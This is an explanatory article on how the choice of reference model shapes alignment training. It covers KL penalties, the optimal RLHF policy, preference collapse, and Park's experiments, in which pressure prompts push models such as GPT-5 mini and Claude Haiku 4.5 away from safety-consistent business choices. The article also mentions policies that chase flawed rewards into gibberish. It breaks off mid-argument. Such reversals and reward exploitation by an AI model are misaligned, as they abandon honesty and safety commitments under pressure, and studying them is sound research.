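# How the choice of reference point shapes what alignment training counts as success

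## What a reference point is and where it enters training

Alignment training is the part of building a language model in which developers shape its behaviour, including what it helps with, how honest and careful its answers are, and how well it works through a problem. Developers keep the model close to an earlier version of itself, may train it to copy stronger models, and at the end compare its results with someone else's. A reference point is the model, person or score that the trained model is compared with in each of these steps, and much of what counts as success depends on which one the developers choose.

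The same model, giving the same answers, can look like a success or a failure depending on what it is compared with. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model to give careful medical advice, and doctors grade its answers from 0 to 100. (All the scores here are invented.) After training, the model scores 61. Its base model, the model from which training started, scored 40, so the training looks like a clear success. A specialist, a model that the company trained only for medicine, scores 75. The general model has covered 21 of the 35 points between base and specialist, a "gap recovered" of 60 per cent, so the training now looks like a partial success. Practising physicians who answer the same questions score 88, and compared with them the model fails. The company's previous release, the predecessor, scored 63, so customers who upgrade get slightly worse medical advice than before.

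### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the model the previous one produced. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this next-token training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses, so that the model answers a question instead of continuing it. The last stage is learning from preferences or rewards. In the standard version, the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm makes the highly rated ones more probable. This stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the ratings derive from human judgements.

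The training recipe has grown considerably. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts with InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for learning what people prefer, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, a second fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and reinforcement learning again. In several 2026 recipes, the developer starts with a shared round of fine-tuning, then trains separate specialists (nine for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, more than ten for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra) and uses them as teachers for one final model.

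Because training has many stages, "base model" has no fixed meaning. Many authors use the term only for a model that has just finished pretraining. Here it is more useful to define a stage's base model as whatever model that stage starts from. In RLHF, that model has normally already been through supervised fine-tuning. The size of a gain "over the base model" can therefore differ greatly between the two definitions.

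### Policies and rewards

The theory treats a model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training raises or lowers these probabilities. Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*). For example, a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18.

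A reward is a number attached to a prompt and a response together. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the answer with the known solution and return 1 or 0. Nobody has such a program for helpfulness or tact, so developers collect human comparisons between pairs of responses and fit a second network, the reward model, to them. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

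$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards have an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73 per cent. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that this chance depends only on the difference in reward. Adding 10 to every reward does not change the predicted preferences. A reward learned this way therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 3 means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

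Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains the policy on preference pairs. It still needs an earlier model as a reference, because it scores each response by how much more probable the response is under the trained policy than under the earlier model. Five of the seven preference methods in Raheja and Pochhi's comparison require such a reference model.

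### KL divergence

To hold a policy near another one, or to pull it towards another one, developers need a measure of how far apart the two are. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The calculation takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each response, weights it by how often $P$ produces that response, and sums the weighted values. The total is in nats if the logarithms are natural, and it is zero if the distributions are identical.

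Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem and the model can only praise or criticise it. The earlier model praises with probability 0.99 and criticises with probability 0.01. After training, the policy does each half the time. With the trained policy as $P$ and the earlier model as $Q$, criticism contributes $0.5 \times \ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.96$ and praise contributes $0.5 \times \ln(0.5/0.99) = -0.34$, so the divergence is 1.61 nats. Swapping the two policies in the formula, so that the terms are weighted by the earlier model's probabilities, gives 0.64 nats.

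Lambert notes that practitioners still say "KL distance", although a true distance would not depend on the order of the two models. In RLHF the trained policy normally goes on the left. This order, called reverse KL, penalizes new behaviour heavily and lost behaviour lightly. If the earlier model gave praise and criticism equally often and training leaves only praise, the reverse KL is just 0.69 nats. If training introduces a response to which the earlier model gave probability zero, the reverse KL is infinite. Forward KL, which uses the opposite order, is infinite if training removes a response altogether but can stay small if training adds a new one.

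Which order applies depends largely on where the text comes from. In supervised fine-tuning, the responses come from a fixed dataset, and Lambert's 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* shows that minimising the usual loss is the same as minimising forward KL from the data to the model. When the model writes its own responses during training, the natural quantity is reverse KL, which is easy to estimate by sampling many responses from the policy and averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

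Developers can also choose the other order for a penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares both orders on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematical reasoning, and reverse KL worked better. The paper suggests this is because forward KL kept the model's answers more varied than is useful for mathematics. The comparison covers only one small model and one kind of task, and forward KL might well work better for a creative-writing model.

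### Constraint, target and yardstick

A reference point can do three different jobs. As a constraint, it is something the trained policy pays for leaving. RLHF maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the anchor, the policy that the penalty keeps the model close to (papers call it the reference policy), and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. Go back to the poem, and let the reward be 1 for criticism and 0 for praise. Moving from 1 per cent criticism to 50 per cent raises the expected reward by 0.49. With $\beta = 0.1$ the move costs 0.16 and is worth making. With $\beta = 0.5$ it costs 0.81, and the policy would do better to stay where it was. (The objective has an exact solution, the anchor reweighted by reward.) The penalty exists because a policy that chases an imperfect reward without restraint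 can go badly wrong; Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and readable mathematics with wildly wrong answers. Most RLHF implementations used it as of 2026, though some large recipes for tool-using agents have dropped it.

When the reference point is a target, the model is trained to copy it. The formula can be the same KL divergence, with a teacher's probabilities in place of the anchor's. The two uses can be told apart by how the divergence changes during training. A policy normally starts out identical to its anchor, so the divergence starts at zero and tends to grow, whereas the divergence from a teacher starts well above zero and training is supposed to reduce it. The order of the two distributions matters here too. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that forward KL pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might write,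 which can leave a small student with its probability spread too thin, while reverse KL lets it settle on one of the teacher's likely answers and ignore the rest.

A yardstick enters only when someone measures the result. It doesn't directly affect the model's weights, but it has an indirect effect once developers use it to choose among training runs. Even the KL divergence can be used only as a yardstick. Lambert's lecture includes a run on the open model OLMo 2 in which the reward climbs while the logged KL from the reference model rises and then fluctuates. The penalty strength in that run was zero, so the reference model did not constrain the policy, and the KL curve only recorded how far the policy had moved from it.

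The four reference points of the medical example fit these jobs unequally well.

| | Constraint | Target | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The usual anchor | Seldom | The "before" score |
| Specialist | Seldom | Teacher for a general model | Upper mark for a general model |
| Human experts | Not directly | Authors of model answers | Expert baseline |
| Predecessor | If training continues from it | If it writes training data | Check for regressions |

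Human experts cannot be an anchor in the strict sense, because the penalty needs the anchor's probability for every sampled response, and nobody can measure that probability for a person. Human writing can serve as a looser constraint. InstructGPT's training objective included a term that kept ordinary pretraining text probable, in order to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks. Earlier versions of a model can serve as the anchor or supply training data. Lambert notes that the anchor is most often the instruction-tuned model but can be a previous checkpoint from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek drew the first fine-tuning data for R1, more than 100,000 reasoning samples, from an earlier checkpoint called R1-Zero.

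A reference point used in training often also serves as a yardstick for the results. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared several alignment methods on models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The methods that use an anchor took the fine-tuned model as that anchor, and its score was also a baseline for judging them. Up to 7 billion parameters, the extra training brought virtually no gain over fine-tuning alone. For the main comparison, GPT-4 judged each model's responses against held-out examples of the texts that fine-tuning copies, many of them written by people. Texts of this kind were therefore both the target of fine-tuning and the main yardstick for the next stage. A perfect imitator of them would win half the comparisons, so a score of 50 per cent, which sounds mediocre, meant parity with the kind of material the model had learned from. Only the two largest Llama models,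 under two of the four methods, reached that mark.

### Two similar terms

Policy-gradient algorithms, used in most reinforcement learning on language models, subtract a "baseline" from each reward, commonly the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Han and Hu show that this doesn't change the expected update if the baseline doesn't depend on the response being evaluated, and that a group average including the response's own reward only rescales the update. Subtracting the baseline therefore reduces noise but does not by itself change which policy is best. This guarantee can fail when the algorithm reuses responses from a slightly different policy and caps the weights that correct for the difference, as many implementations do.

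The other term, "reference point", comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, such as their current wealth, and feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. Ethayarajh and colleagues adapted the idea for KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), a training method that learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. For each response, KTO takes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the anchor. It then compares the result with a reference point, which is an estimate of the KL divergence between the two policies and changes during training.

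## How a penalty for leaving the base model limits what training can reach

For a single prompt $x$, the KL-penalised objective of RLHF is

$$J(\pi) = \bar r(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\bar r(\pi)$ is the average reward of the policy's responses. An exact formula gives the policy that maximises $J$, and the anchor's probabilities are built into it.

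### The solution

Multiply the anchor's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big).$$

To check that no policy does better, take logarithms, solve for the reward and substitute the result into the objective. The anchor's probabilities cancel, which leaves

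$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gets the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics, where it is the Gibbs distribution, and to control theory of the 2000s, and adds that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

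The last equation also makes the distinction between a constraint and a target less clear. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) stresses that maximising reward minus penalty is the same task as pulling the policy towards $\pi^*$ in reverse KL. Developers who use an anchor as a constraint are in effect setting a target that depends on both the anchor and the reward.

The solution is easiest to read as a ratio between two responses:

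$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Only the difference in reward between two responses matters, so the arbitrary zero point of a learned reward has no effect here. If one response's reward is higher by $\beta$, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 2.7. A difference of ten times $\beta$ multiplies them by about 22,000.

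If the anchor gives a response probability zero, its probability stays at zero whatever the reward. Zhao points out that this case hardly arises in practice, since a neural language model normally gives every token some probability, but that the probability of a whole sequence can still be astronomically small. A 500-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. (What counts is usually the combined probability of all the responses that would earn the reward, which can be far larger.)

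In practice, therefore, what training can reach is limited by how rare a response is under the anchor. A response that is $k$ times rarer than its rival needs a reward lead of $\beta \ln k$ to become equally likely, so it needs either a large reward or a small $\beta$. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) also shows that if rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, the penalty keeps every response within a factor of $e^{2B/\beta}$ of its anchor probability. (Kang's paper, like several others, writes the inverse of $\beta$.) *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a bound of the same form and contrasts it with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the best policy can put all its probability on one action and the ratio has no limit. For rewards from 0 to 1, the maximum factor is about 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta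 = 0.1$. Even at $\beta = 0.1$, a response that starts at one in ten billion cannot rise above roughly two in a million.

The penalty is partly meant to impose this cap. According to Zhao, it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model has training data and where the language is known to be sound. But if a brilliant answer and a piece of gibberish that the reward model overrates are equally rare under the anchor and have the same score, training raises the probability of both by the same factor.

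### An example with three answers

Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways. The worst answer has reward 0 and anchor probability 0.90, the middle one has reward 0.5 and probability 0.09, and the best has reward 1 and probability 0.01. With $\beta = 0.5$ the multipliers are $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 = 2.72$ and $e^2 = 7.39$. The products are 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074, which add up to 1.219. Dividing by this total gives the best answer a probability of about 6 per cent, six times its anchor probability. The model still gives the worst answer about three times in four.

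With $\beta = 0.1$, the multipliers are 1, 148 and 22,026, and the best answer ends up with a probability of about 94 per cent. In the next case, $\beta$ stays at 0.1, but the anchor gives the best answer a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, and the difference goes to the worst answer.

| Answer | Reward | Anchor | Result, β = 0.5 | Result, β = 0.1 | Second anchor | Result, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
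| Worst | 0 | 0.90 | 0.739 | 0.004 | 0.9099 | 0.055 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.201 | 0.057 | 0.09 | 0.811 |
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 0.061 | 0.939 | 0.0001 | 0.134 |

The best answer now reaches only 13 per cent, and the middle one becomes the most likely. The rewards and $\beta$ are the same as before, so the whole difference comes from the anchor. To bring the best answer back to 94 per cent, the developers would have to raise its reward from 1 to about 1.46 or cut $\beta$ to about 0.052.

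Both runs at $\beta = 0.1$ are complete successes by their own objective, because each policy is the exact optimum, but their expected rewards are 0.97 and 0.54. Neither the reward model nor the training algorithm is at fault for the lower score, though someone who saw only that score might well blame one of them.

### Choosing β when answers are right or wrong

The formula becomes simpler when a program marks each answer 1 or 0. All correct answers then have the same multiplier, so the trained model's success rate depends only on the base model's success rate and $\beta$. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Dymetman works out which $\beta$ gives a success rate of 90 per cent. A base model that is right half the time needs $\beta = 0.45$, and one that is right a tenth of the time needs 0.23. A base model that is already right 90 per cent of the time needs no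 training, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$.

The value of $\beta$ that raises a base model's success rate from 10 to 90 per cent would raise a 1 per cent rate to only about 45 per cent, and a 50 per cent rate to about 99. The results of an experiment that uses the same $\beta$ on several base models therefore depend heavily on the models' initial success rates. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the success rate they want and calculate $\beta$ from it. They would first have to estimate the base model's success rate, for instance by marking a batch of its answers.

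The KL divergence needed for a given success rate $\mu$ also has a simple form. If the base model succeeds with probability $A$, the minimum is

$$\mu \ln\frac{\mu}{A} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-A}.$$

To reach 90 per cent accuracy, a policy needs a KL divergence from the base model of at least 0.37 nats if the base model's accuracy is 50 per cent, 1.76 nats if it is 10 per cent and 3.82 nats if it is 1 per cent. The minimum for perfect accuracy is also finite and equals $-\ln A$, where $A$ is the base model's accuracy. For a base model that is right 10 per cent of the time, this is 2.3 nats.

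### The deviation budget

The same quantity can serve as a limit instead of a price. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, starts from a business problem. A company buys access to a finished model, writes its own prompts, and wants to know which recommendations it can get from the model at all. Park assumes that the vendor's training lets the model's recommendations move only a certain distance from their default. The reachable set then contains every distribution $p$ over recommendations that satisfies

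$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, p_0\big) \le \kappa,$$

where $p_0$ is the model's behaviour under a neutral prompt and $\kappa$ is the deviation budget. A limit on the model's full responses implies the same limit on its recommendations, because sorting many different texts into "option A" and "option B" can only shrink a KL divergence.

Suppose the model recommends option B by default, with probability $p_0$. A reversal means that B drops below one half, and the cheapest reversal stops just past that point. The minimum budget is therefore

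$$\kappa_{\mathrm{rev}} = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{p_0} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{1-p_0}.$$

Moving the model to an even split takes about 0.51 nats when the default has probability 0.90, 1.61 nats at 0.99 and 2.76 nats at 0.999. Each additional nine in that probability adds roughly 1.15 nats. Turning a model that recommends B nine times in ten into one that recommends A nine times in ten takes 1.76 nats, more than three times as much as bringing it to an even split.

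A budget sets a hard limit on distance from the base model, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh the RLHF penalty at any finite distance. Under the penalty, option A becomes as likely as the alternative when its reward lead reaches $\beta \ln\big(p_0/(1-p_0)\big)$, which is 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9 times $\beta$ for the three defaults. If rewards run from 0 to 1, training can reverse the recommendation only when $\beta$ is below about 0.46, 0.22 and 0.14, respectively.

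### Park's experiments

Park wrote 20 business dilemmas with two options each. Option B fit vendors' published alignment aims, and option A served a legitimate business goal at some cost to those aims. In one scenario, contamination in a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can continue production and monitor the contamination (A) or halt production and look for the source (B). The scenarios covered physical safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, autonomy and the welfare of third parties. Each model answered every scenario under a neutral prompt and under three prompts that pushed towards A by invoking shareholder demands, a financial crisis or competitors who had already chosen A. Each model gave 50 answers per combination of scenario and prompt, or 4,000 in total.

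The models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Meta's open 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one only pretrained (Base) and one that also had instruction tuning and alignment training (Instruct). Park counted a reversal only when the model favoured B or split evenly under the neutral prompt.

| | Llama Base | Llama Instruct | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios where B was the default | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
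| Average share of B, neutral prompt | 0.49 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reversals under pressure | 20 of 30 | 5 of 57 | 15 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

Llama Base's reversal threshold averaged 0.029 nats across the ten scenarios where it leaned towards B. Llama Instruct's averaged 0.58 nats across the 12 scenarios where it gave at least one A. In seven other scenarios, all 50 of its neutral answers were B, and Park puts the threshold at 0.66 nats or more. Neither of the commercial models, GPT and Claude, reversed on physical safety or honesty. On third-party welfare, GPT reversed in seven of nine cases and Claude in one.

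A second study asked the two Llama models to rank five stakeholders (shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability) in eight business decisions, 50 times each. Llama Base put shareholders first in 69 per cent of rankings and customers first in 8 per cent. For Llama Instruct, the figures were 28 and 42 per cent. Park converted the rankings into weights and measured their distance from equal weighting as the sum of the absolute differences. The distance was 0.316 for Llama Base and 0.300 for Llama Instruct, so alignment training changed which group most often came first but left the priorities about as uneven as before.

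### What the experiments can support

Park concludes that alignment training shrinks the reachable set and that better prompting cannot restore it, but the experiments support a narrower claim, because Park varied the prompts given to finished models and did not train any. Park describes the thresholds as diagnostics, not as a model of how vendors train, and no one outside the companies knows the anchor or the penalty behind GPT or Claude. The RLHF penalty compares two policies on the same input, whereas a new prompt changes the input, so even a policy that stays very close to its anchor on every prompt may answer two different prompts in opposite ways.

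GPT chose B in every neutral answer, yet in five of its 15 reversals the share of B fell from 50 answers out of 50 to none. Claude's single reversal was just as complete. Even with a generous allowance for sampling error, a swing of that size is more than 2 nats. This is consistent with Park's model, because the budget may differ between scenarios, but then the default is little help in predicting what a prompt can achieve. GPT and Claude had identical defaults in all 20 scenarios but very different reversal rates.

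The Llama pair is the best evidence on training, and it does not show a smaller budget either. From Park's published shares one can calculate how far each pressure prompt moved the model. The average is about 0.09 nats for Llama Base and about 0.18 nats for the 12 scenarios in which Llama Instruct was not unanimous. The largest single shift was also greater for Instruct, 0.86 nats against 0.45. By this measure the aligned model moved further and reversed less often, because it started much further from the halfway line. (In percentage points Llama Base moved more, from an average of 58 to 43 per cent against 92 to 82 per cent for Instruct across all its eligible scenarios.)

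Park also reports that reversals became rarer as the threshold rose. Pressure reversed two of the four Llama Instruct scenarios with thresholds below 0.3 nats, one of three in each of the next two groups, and none of the nine above 1 nat or with unanimous defaults. The samples are small, and almost any theory would predict this pattern, since a model that starts at 98 per cent must drop further to reverse than one that starts at 66 per cent.

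Llama Base is also an awkward benchmark. In four of its ten eligible scenarios, between 50% and 52% of answers were B. With 50 answers, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so some of its reversals may be little more than noise. The scenario texts also always list the alignment-consistent option as B, and a small pretrained model told to reply with a single letter may be responding partly to the letters themselves. Its even split might reflect indifference or confusion more than flexibility.

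The ranking study leaves a similar gap. Park's formula gives a minimum budget of only about 0.05 nats for either model to reach equal weights, but the study did not try any prompts to see whether the models could meet that requirement.

The experiments do document a large change in the starting point, which bears directly on penalised training. If a developer used each Llama model as the anchor for a further round of RLHF, option A would need a reward lead to become as likely as B in a typical scenario where B is the default. For Llama Base, where the default's average share is 0.58, that lead would be $0.32\beta$. For Llama Instruct, where it is 0.92, the lead would be $2.4\beta$, about seven and a half times as much. No one has observed this result, but the calculation depends only on the measured defaults and the known solution.

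### Why training can miss a policy within reach

The formula gives the best policy but not a way to reach it. Reinforcement learning cannot reinforce a response that the policy never produces. Suppose that, in the three-answer example, a checker accepts only the best answer and gives the other two zero. If the model generates eight responses per update, the best answer appears at least once in 7.7 per cent of updates when its probability is 0.01, and in 0.08 per cent when its probability is 0.0001. In all other updates, the eight responses all score zero, and algorithms that subtract the group's average reward get no signal from identical scores.

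*Knapsack RL* (2025) gives a formula for the number of responses needed before a prompt is likely to produce both a success and a failure. A 95 per cent chance takes about 300 responses if each succeeds with probability 0.01, and about 30,000 if the probability is 0.0001. Partial credit for the middle answer would provide a signal sooner, but at first that signal would mostly favour the middle answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) analyses an idealised model in which training settles on a wrong answer before sampling the rare correct ones. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a constructed case that, even with exact gradients and no sampling, the best response can become far rarer before it becomes common.

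In a controlled experiment, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce one exact film quotation and gave a reward only for the full text. Qwen2-7B, which already produced it about 3.5 per cent of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5 per cent, never did. The two models also differ in size and generation, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that starting probability made the difference. But they also changed the starting probability directly, by fine-tuning models towards the quotation or away from it. The models tuned towards it learned it quickly, and those tuned away from it failed to learn it.

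The type of reward matters as much as the starting probability. Clay and colleagues found that a reward for partial progress, such as spelling closer to the quotation's, can teach a behaviour that the base model almost never shows. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a similar result for a simplified class of language models. If the base model gives the correct response a reasonable probability, the number of scored answers needed grows roughly in proportion to one over that probability. If it doesn't, and only the finished response is scored, the number can grow exponentially with the response's length. Feedback after every token removes the exponential growth. For a response of 20 tokens with ten options for each, someone guessing whole responses has $10^{20}$ sequences to try, while someone told whether each token is correct before guessing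 the next needs at most 200 guesses.

A better algorithm cannot fully make up for a base model that rarely produces good responses. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that the base model's coverage, meaning how readily it produces near-optimal responses, sets a minimum running time for every algorithm in the paper's framework. Algorithms need good coverage to find good responses with a reasonable amount of computation, even though they can learn from few examples without it.

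*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that a non-trivial share became solvable during training. The paper interprets this as new reasoning capacity. The result does not contradict the formula, since 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 per cent. But it shows a weakness in analysing each prompt separately, because all prompts share the same network weights, and training on easier problems can therefore raise the probability of a correct answer on a problem for which the model has never received a reward.

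A given network may also be unable to represent the best distribution, because the formula ranges over all possible distributions. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The trained model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it cannot learn the rule. At $\beta = 0.2$ it puts 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it puts 97 per cent on just one of them. The ideal policy would keep all nine, with about 49 per cent of its probability on the six that don't repeat a single token. A larger model that can represent the ideal policy also collapsed when Dymetman trained it with exact gradients and a very small $\beta$. In practice, lowering $\beta$ to make a rare answer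 more likely can cause the model to lose most of its other good answers.

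## Which flaws of the base model the penalty preserves

Under a KL penalty, the best policy is the anchor reweighted by reward, so any answer the anchor favours starts with an advantage that the reward has to overcome. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that this can distort the result even when the reward model reproduces human preferences exactly, because the trained policy generally does not express those preferences in the right proportions.

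### When people disagree

Take a question with two answers, where 30 per cent of people prefer A and 70 per cent prefer B. In the Bradley–Terry model, this split gives B a reward lead of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Suppose the anchor nevertheless answers A 99 per cent of the time, perhaps because its training text leaned that way. The trained policy's odds are then

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{0.99}{0.01} \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

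With $\beta = 1$, the odds of A fall from 99 to about 42, but the policy still answers A 97.7 per cent of the time, so the majority's view has almost no effect. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ raises the second factor to the tenth power, and A drops to 2.0 per cent of answers, although almost a third of people prefer it.

| β | Share of A, anchor at 99% | Share of A, anchor at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 30.0% |
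| 0.5 | 94.8% | 15.5% |
| 0.2 | 58.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.156 | 30% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

A $\beta$ of about 0.156 happens to give the right split for the first anchor, but if the anchor is evenly split, the same value almost eliminates A. A training run normally uses one $\beta$ for thousands of prompts, and the anchor's bias varies in direction and size across them, so no single value can get all the proportions right.

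Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this bias, in which the policy virtually disregards a minority's preference. In their limiting case, the anchor never gives one of the answers. They also show that the bias remains if another divergence from the same general family replaces KL, and that stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities to see how lopsided real anchors are. For both Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, the anchor very often put nearly all the probability on one response of the pair, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is weaker evidence about opinions than it may seem, because a short response can be millions of times more probable than a long one that makes the same point. Xiao and colleagues suspect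 that length explains much of the pattern. A model's leaning on an issue depends on the combined probability of all the texts that express each view, which they did not measure.

### Separating variety from closeness

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, extend the formula to any number of answers. If $p(y)$ is the share of people who like answer $y$ best, the optimal policy is proportional to

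$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\; p(y)^{1/\beta}.$$

Developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100. With a neutral anchor and $\beta = 0.1$, an 80 to 20 split becomes 99.9999 to 0.0001.

The KL penalty only partly explains this loss of variety, though Slocum and colleagues blame it. Xiao and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the best policy would give the most popular answer every time, even if people were split 51 to 49. The penalty works against this, but at the usual settings it is too weak to do much, and a stronger penalty brings back the anchor's biases.

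The difficulty is that a single number controls two things. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy's responses are improbable under the anchor, minus the policy's entropy, which is high when its responses are varied. Slocum and colleagues give each part its own weight in a method called Soft Preference Learning:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha\,(\text{entropy}) - \beta\,(\text{cross-entropy}), \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p(y)^{1/\alpha}.$$

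Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives ordinary RLHF. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy in the example above would answer A about 40 per cent of the time. This is much closer to the true 30 per cent than 97.7 or 2.0 per cent, but the anchor still has some influence on the policy.

The experiments used DPO-style training on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. When prompted for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the model trained with ordinary DPO kept naming the doctor Amelia, while the one trained with Soft Preference Learning gave more varied names and plots. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, also adds variety but soon produces nonsense. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than temperature alone on all nine combinations of measures in the main comparison. It also made the model's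 confidence on multiple-choice questions match its accuracy more closely.

In mathematics, the new method's benefit depended on how hard the problem was. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely approach helps. On the hardest grade-school problems, the new method beat DPO by 10 per cent with 128 attempts per problem, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's 128-attempt result.

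Quality fell when Slocum and colleagues moved $\alpha$ towards 1, the value at which the formula no longer exaggerates majorities. They suggest that noise in the data may be one reason. Raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the preference dataset for the story experiments, and much of this disagreement may be random error. If so, exaggerating the majority helps cancel out mistakes, as a majority vote does. Matching the proportions of raters' choices makes sense for questions of taste or politics, but if 30 per cent of raters chose the wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, the model should not give that answer 30 per cent of the time.

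### Staying close to an imitator

An anchor can also be flawed because it only approximates the people whose behaviour the developers trust. A pretrained language model predicts what people would write. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can stay close to such a predictor and still do things none of those people would do.

Part of the problem is that a policy can be close in KL divergence to an imitator that is close to people, yet be far from people itself. Suppose people never take a certain action, and an imitator gives it a probability of 1 per cent but otherwise matches them. KL(people ‖ imitator) is then about 0.01 nats, so the imitator predicts people very well. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action that people never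 take.

The main argument has four premises:

1. In a new situation, a good imitator is uncertain. It has no record of what its demonstrators do there, so it has to give some probability to actions that they would in fact never take.
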